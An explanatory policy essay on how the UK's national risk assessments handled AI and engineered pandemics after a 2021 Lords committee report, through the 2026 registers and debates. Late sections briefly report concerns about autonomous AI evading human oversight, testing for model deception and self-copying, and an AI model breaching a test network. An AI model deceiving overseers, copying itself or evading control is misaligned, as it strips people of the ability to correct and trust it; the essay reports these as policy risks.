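The committee wanted the government to replace the NSRA with a National Security Risk and Resilience Assessment. Officials would look five years ahead and reassess every risk annually, and high-velocity risks more often. They would add a 15-year assessment of the most significant risks and those that were chronic, unlikely or unpredictable in timing. Where a risk could take several forms, they would write several scenarios, including some in which one failure led to others. They would keep the existing chart of impact against likelihood and add one of impact against vulnerability, meaning how exposed the country was.

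The committee also wanted officials to group risks using a system by the German risk researcher Ortwin Renn. He assesses risks on nine features, including whether the damage is reversible, how long it lasts and how unfairly it falls on different people. He then sorts them into six classes, named after figures and objects in Greek mythology, so that officials can consider risks that need similar management together. Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland use variations of the system.

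| Renn's class | Main features | Example in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Sword of Damocles | low likelihood, high impact | nuclear energy |
| Cyclops | high impact, uncertain likelihood | earthquakes |
| Pythia | likelihood and impact both highly uncertain | human interventions in ecosystems |
| Pandora's box | both uncertain, with lasting, widespread and irreversible damage | organic pollutants |
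| Cassandra | both high and fairly well known, but the damage comes late | climate change |
| Medusa | both low, but public and expert views differ widely | mobile phones |

The committee did not apply these proposals to AI, so any judgement about whether they would have identified its risks is an inference. The vulnerability chart looks most useful, because officials can fill it in without estimating a probability. They could ask how well hospitals or the electricity grid would cope if an AI system they depended on failed. Stephen Cave suggested something similar to the committee when he proposed starting from outcomes. Using several scenarios would also help, because one scenario could not represent both a wave of disinformation and an accident in an automated power network. The 15-year assessment would suit AI harms that build up slowly or seem unlikely in the near future.

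Renn's classes are harder to use for new and fast-changing risks. AI as a whole seems to belong with Pythia, because both its likelihood of causing a disaster and the scale of the damage are very uncertain, though particular harms from it could belong in other classes. An engineered pandemic fits Cyclops better, since few people doubt that its impact could be enormous. Officials might learn something from arguing about the classes, but only after somebody had raised the risk with them.

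Officials cannot review a risk that no department has submitted, so more frequent reviews would still have depended on departments' first search for risks. The House of Lords committee also did not explain how officials should measure velocity. The list of changes does not mention the minimum likelihood that Hargreaves described, although a longer window would help some growing risks reach it.

### Horizon scanning and the proposed Office

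Identifying new risks would therefore have depended heavily on horizon scanning. The committee used definitions from the Government Office for Science. "Futures" means various approaches to thinking about what may happen, and "foresight" means the tools for doing so, such as scenarios and horizon scanning, which should look beyond the current parliamentary term.

Many witnesses wanted the risk assessment to use futures methods. Singapore already used them extensively and tied its scenarios to government strategy and the budget cycle. That link matters because departments find it harder to ignore scenarios that are tied to their budgets. Simon Beard warned the committee about the "hype" surrounding futures work. He thought it succeeded when it was transparent, open to challenge and carried out by a diverse group.

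The committee asked only that the government "make more use of systems thinking and Futures techniques" when assessing risks and developing policy. It did not ask for a dedicated programme to look for catastrophic or technological risks. It also did not recommend connecting the NSRA to the scanning planned at the new Office for Science and Technology Strategy, although it had noticed that gap. Vallance was to lead the new office and also reviewed the NSRA, so he could have carried a warning from one to the other, but this informal link might not last if the adviser changed.

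A more ambitious proposal was an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, outside the ordinary departments and led by a Government Chief Risk Officer. Its staff would set standards, audit the government's preparations and publish independent analysis. They could commission research and set up temporary expert groups, and a permanent advisory council would challenge their work. The former minister Sir Oliver Letwin had argued for an independent body because he thought a minister for resilience would never be senior enough to make the Treasury fund preparations for disasters that had not happened.

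Such an Office could have commissioned a study of AI without waiting for a department to take an interest. It is less clear whether the study would have changed the NSRA, because the House of Lords committee wanted the Civil Contingencies Secretariat to keep producing the assessment with contributions from departments and did not propose giving the Office power to add a risk.

### How far general resilience can help

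The committee's answer to dangers nobody had predicted was generalised resilience. One of the main arguments for it came in written evidence from Spiegelhalter and his colleague Alexandra Freeman, who said that different disasters often have similar knock-on consequences, so planners could start with the consequences and work backwards. Tim Watson, a professor of cyber security at Warwick, said that preparing too narrowly for listed dangers can damage a country's general ability to cope, though he still thought the list was worth having. Officials already drew up National Resilience Planning Assumptions, which combined the common consequences of the NSRA's risks with their greatest plausible scale and duration.

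Preparing for the loss of a service, whatever the cause, works well for infrastructure. A solar storm, a cyber attack or a fault in an AI control system could cut off electricity, and a hospital needs a backup generator in each case. Preparing for a power cut would therefore protect against many events that nobody had listed. Jim Hall, an Oxford professor of climate and environmental risks, told the committee that 40% of the electricity failures his team had tested led to failures in other infrastructure.

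Covid-19 also gives the argument some support. The government had considered as many as 750,000 deaths from influenza, and a country ready for the consequences of that scenario would have had much, but not all, of what it needed. Tests, for example, have to suit the particular virus, and Cassidy Nelson criticised the shortage of testing capacity early in the pandemic.

General resilience is much less useful when people need to prevent the harm at its source. Hospital beds and protective equipment can reduce deaths from an engineered pathogen, but only after someone has released it. Nelson's proposals for controlling dangerous research would take effect earlier, and planners would be unlikely to think of them by starting from a list of consequences. Similarly, a good plan for power cuts would not help the government decide which AI systems to test before companies used them. Resilience also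 depends on enough of society surviving to recover, which may not happen in the worst cases.

The House of Lords committee recognised part of this difficulty. It quoted Walport's complaint that officials had used the risk assessment mainly to manage emergencies and clear up, and not enough for prevention. It told departments to aim for prevention or mitigation where possible. It wanted an assessment organised around common consequences, but also asked for a short additional list of risks that had very severe consequences or needed specialised planning. It left the government to decide which risks should be on the list, though an engineered pandemic would have been an obvious candidate and AI a plausible one.

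## What the government accepted, and how later assessments treated AI

The UK government replied on 17 March 2022 in *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks*. Ministers agreed with the spirit of the committee's report and rejected only two recommendations. One would have made infrastructure operators publish audited plans for keeping their services running, and the other would have paid volunteers for work they missed during an emergency. Ministers did not mention AI, which is unsurprising because the committee had not asked them to do anything about it. Seven other proposals were relevant to new technology.

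| Proposal | Answer | Reason or plan |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year window | Partly accepted | Up to five years where appropriate, but estimates for malicious risks were too uncertain beyond two |
| 15-year assessments | No direct answer | Officials would assess chronic risks separately |
| More frequent review of fast-changing risks | Accepted in another form | A "live" NSRA, updated according to need |
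| Futures techniques | Accepted | Training had already begun |
| Publication of the Official-Sensitive NSRA by default | Accepted in principle only | Information should go to those who need it |
| Independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience | Deferred | It might weaken departments' accountability, and two reviews were unfinished |
| Renewed Biological Security Strategy | Accepted | The government had already promised one |

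Under the split window, officials could assess the accidental escape of a pathogen over five years, but they would still assess its deliberate release, or a cyber attack that used AI, over two. The government therefore kept the short window for some of the fast-growing technological risks that had prompted Lord Rees's complaint.

In their response on the 15-year assessments, ministers addressed only chronic risks, although the committee also had unlikely and very serious risks in mind. Their response could help with AI harms that build up slowly, but not with an engineered pandemic, which would be sudden and unlikely.

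A live NSRA was in one way more ambitious than the annual review the committee had proposed, because officials could change an assessment at any time. But ministers set no minimum frequency for reviews and did not take up the idea of velocity, so somebody would have to notice that a risk had changed before officials could give it priority.

The UK government promised a study of how long-term trends, including the use of digital technology, might alter the risks in the NSRA or create new ones. A new unit in the Government Office for Science would also gather information on emerging technology. These steps partly closed the gap the committee had noticed between horizon scanning and the NSRA, although ministers did not say that the unit's findings would be used in the assessment.

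### The Lords debate of January 2023

Peers debated the report on 12 January 2023, a few weeks after the government published a Resilience Framework with plans up to 2030. Lord Clement-Jones, a member of the committee, told the House of Lords that members had found planning inadequate for "generational" risks such as climate change and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. None of the report's 59 numbered items contains this finding, so his remark is better evidence of how one member understood the inquiry than of what the committee agreed.

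Lord Rees warned that viruses worse than Covid-19, "perhaps even artificially engineered", could emerge at any time. He said a two-year outlook was too short for engineered pandemics and massive cyber attacks because both threats were growing, and suggested planning perhaps 20 years ahead.

Baroness Neville-Rolfe, the Cabinet Office minister who replied, described AI as a chronic risk that, like climate change, posed continuous challenges and needed a different response from acute risks such as flooding or terrorism. On biology, she told the House of Lords that the renewed strategy would strengthen security in Europe and stimulate research in the life sciences, but she did not address engineered viruses. When a peer asked whether the NSRA would look further ahead than five years, she agreed that the next five were the main focus and offered to discuss it with him later.

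Her classification of AI had practical consequences. In the system the government was building, each acute risk has a scenario, two scores and a place on the chart, but a chronic risk has none of these. That treatment suits gradual job losses or a growing dependence on automated systems much better than it suits a sudden AI accident.

The clearest official credit for the committee also came in the debate, when Neville-Rolfe said its recommendations had informed the new NSRA, as had a Royal Academy of Engineering review published in September 2021, before the committee's report. In their written response, ministers had said they had identified many of the improvements themselves. Lord Robertson of Port Ellen, a committee member, anticipated this defence, saying that neither ministers nor officials had given the inquiry the impression that they were treating the problems urgently. Both accounts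 could be true, since officials may have known about the faults without hurrying to correct them.

Neville-Rolfe told the House of Lords that the government had appointed a head of resilience and had chosen not to create a new body. The government had therefore rejected an independent Office, after earlier deferring the decision. A witness to another parliamentary committee said the government had not created a chief risk officer either.

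### AI in the later risk registers

The next public register appeared in August 2023. Officials based it directly on the NSRA they completed in 2022, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. Departments still owned and assessed the risks.

Press accounts of how this edition treated AI seem to conflict. The BBC reported that it included risks from AI for the first time, while Owen (2023), in *Climate change dropped from government risk register*, wrote that the government had dropped AI along with other chronic risks. Part of the difference comes from the foreword, where the UK government named AI as a technology that brought risks as well as opportunities. "Dropped" is also misleading for AI, which officials had never scored. It is fairer for antimicrobial resistance, which they had scored in 2020.

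The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), published in January, was the first edition to draw on the live NSRA. It describes a "dynamic" process in which officials reassess risks more regularly. It still classified AI as a chronic risk.

The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, includes a separate assessment of AI that describes the risk but does not score it. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science wrote the analysis, which covers 26 long-term risks. They thought probability estimates worked less well for problems that never end, so they used published evidence and workshops about possible futures, then mapped how the risks might affect one another.

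The four pages on AI concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Officials discussed biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, job losses and cyber attacks. They thought openly available models could help less sophisticated attackers in the short term, and that an arms race between countries might later make it harder to agree on how to manage misuse. They warned that progress could outpace safety measures, but did not discuss people losing control of an AI system. They also did not name a lead department.

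The UK government mapped AI's links to outcomes including cyber and biological attacks. Stephen Cave had recommended something similar to the committee in 2021, when he suggested asking how AI might make other disasters more likely. The resemblance does not show that officials took the idea from him. The forewords by the minister Pat McFadden and the chief scientific adviser Angela McLean did not mention the committee. Both justified the analysis by pointing to rapid technological change and a less stable world, and McFadden also cited the pandemic.

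The UK government published its newest register, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July 2026. It covers 87 risks and eight linked scenarios. Defence Online (2026) counted seven new risks, including interference in democracy and several cyber threats. In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the government still classes AI as a chronic risk and says it can automate cyber attacks and make them easier to launch. The government also requires departments to show how chronic risks such as AI make acute events worse, so AI can raise another risk's score without having a score of its own.

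Officials attributed several of the additions to particular events. They linked a new entry on digital failure to the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, and a new entry on cyber attacks against water systems to reported attacks on that sector. These explanations do not rely on the Lords report.

The UK government now assesses most risks over five years but malicious ones over two, because malicious threats "can change much more quickly". In 2022 ministers had instead said that longer estimates were too uncertain. The committee, by contrast, had argued that the speed of change was a reason for officials to look further ahead.

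| Document | Where AI appears | Score for AI itself |
|---|---|---|
| National Risk Register, August 2023 | Foreword | None |
| National Risk Register, January 2025 | Reference to it as a chronic risk | None |
| Chronic Risks Analysis, July 2025 | Its own entry | None |
| National Risk Register, July 2026 | Chronic risk, and a factor in risks such as cyber attack | None |

It is harder to say who is responsible for AI. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered for the Cabinet Office without saying yes or no. He said the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which included such scenarios. That department therefore comes closest to being responsible for AI.

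A weakness of this arrangement is that, although a departmental register may be thorough, loss of control stays outside the public process that gives each acute risk a lead department and a panel of outside experts to challenge the assessment. The classified NSRA may still contain an AI scenario, since officials acknowledge leaving some highly sensitive subjects out of the public version.

The government published a Resilience Action Plan in July 2025 and a progress report a year later, but they add little on AI. In the progress report, the UK government (2026) gave AI a paragraph among the country's longer-term challenges, mentioning jobs, social trust, cyber attacks and realistic fake videos, and promised to "continue to explore the challenges". It said its improvements to crisis response followed recommendations from the Covid-19 Inquiry.

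### Biological security

The government published the renewed Biological Security Strategy in 2023, having promised it for 2022. It aims to make the UK resilient to a range of biological risks by 2030. The committee had asked for an implementation plan so that people could track progress. By July 2026 the government had published a new implementation report and launched a national approach to biosurveillance, the systematic search for signs of disease. The committee may have added pressure, but it did not prompt the renewal, which ministers had already committed to in the Integrated Review, their 2021 review of security and foreign policy.

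The committee's witnesses discussed AI and engineering biology separately, but the UK government has since connected them. Its Chronic Risks Analysis says that large language models were among the developments that had made engineering biology more accessible and so easier to misuse. It also says that malicious actors could combine AI with engineering biology to create weapons, and that scientific tools built with AI could help people make new pathogens.

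Officials listed guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA among the countermeasures, along with spending of more than £1.5 billion a year on biological security. Cassidy Nelson had complained to the committee that companies screened such orders only voluntarily. Guidance may lead more companies to screen orders well, but it does not by itself make screening mandatory.

Officials also treat emerging diseases far more seriously in the public register than before Covid-19, when they expected at most 100 deaths. In the 2026 guide, the UK government plans for a "disease X", caused by an unknown pathogen, that makes up to half the population ill. It gives this a likelihood of 5% to 25% and the highest impact score. Officials previously based their scenario on influenza, but say they learned from the pandemic to prepare for all five routes by which a disease can spread. The UK Health Security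 Agency's own *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2025) covers the next five years.

A contagious pathogen released on purpose still does not fit neatly into any one category of risk. The guide lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks separately from pandemics, as the 2020 register did, and officials now also assess the two over different periods. A planner cannot work out the chance of an engineered pandemic from either entry.

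### Parliament turns to loss of control

No witness on the committee's technology panel in 2021 had described an AI system escaping human control, but the Lords debated that danger five years later. According to the House of Lords Library's briefing for the debate, the motion was about what the government was doing to keep advanced AI "safe and controllable". It cited a warning by the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous systems "which may evade human oversight and control".

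Lord Fairfax opened the House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026 and said that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was the most pressing issue facing humanity. He acknowledged that ControlAI, which campaigns on the subject, had helped with his speech. Speaking for the Conservatives, Camrose (2026), in *AI Systems*, recalled that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had been more of a thought experiment when he first studied AI in 1999, and said the technology was moving faster than anyone had expected. He wanted an agreed definition of AGI. Harding (2026), in *AI Systems*, also concentrated on AGI, though she said she understood why people resisted legislation.

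In answers over the following weeks, ministers said that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI at the point of use, according to the House of Lords' *Superintelligent AI*. For the most advanced models, they relied on the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests them. On 3 February the House of Lords heard that the institute had run more than 30 tests in the previous couple of months for dangers such as deception and a model's ability to copy itself without help. In March, Narayan (2026), a minister at the science department, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government was preparing for the possibility of very rapid progress.

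Regulation at the point of use makes sense for a system that reads medical scans, because a health regulator can judge it by its effects on patients. It is less convincing for a model that could be dangerous before it goes on sale. Testing can find such danger, but someone needs the power to act on the results. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee concluded that the most capable models were advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of legal powers to access models among the gaps in British policy, and discusses a power to stop dangerous activity.

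Two days earlier, a new Lords committee, the National Resilience Committee, had published *Are we ready?* (2026). The report called the government complacent and said that most plans dealt with single emergencies when several might happen at once. It repeated the head of MI5's view that AI was "supercharging" risks from cyber attack to biological weapons. It also asked for a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience and a Chief Resilience Officer at the highest civil service grade, a post similar to the one the earlier Lords committee had requested five years before.

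### A test of the velocity argument

Cyber attack is a recent test case for the committee's argument about velocity. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI model to beat the AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous to release to the general public.

Beating a small, weakly defended network is easier than breaking into a well-protected company. The result also concerns only capability, while officials estimating the likelihood of an attack must consider intent and vulnerability too. Defenders can also use AI. A single result does not give officials a growth rate to use in a forecast.

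Even so, the public assessment can lag well behind a new capability. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, almost 15 months after the last public register and about three months before the next. The register has appeared less often than the committee wanted. The 2023 edition came more than two and a half years after the previous one, and the next two followed at intervals of about a year and a half. But even an annual review could have come almost a year after the announcement, so the case supports the committee's request for extra reviews of fast-changing risks more strongly than its request for an annual cycle.

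The government was not necessarily caught unawares. Officials can update the classified assessment of cyber attack in the live NSRA at any time, and may have done so. Ministers can also act outside the assessment. On 15 April, eight days after Anthropic announced its model, the technology secretary Liz Kendall and the security minister Dan Jarvis published an open letter to business leaders about cyber threats from AI.

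The Chronic Risks Analysis, which contains the government's main public assessment of AI, is more likely to become out of date. The UK government plans to publish the next edition before the end of this Parliament, which could last until 2029. In the current edition, officials wrote that the computing power used to train AI models was doubling every three to four months. At that rate, it would grow between 64 and 256 times in two years. Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and an even rougher guide to how dangerous it is, but at the rate officials reported, a great deal could change before the next edition.
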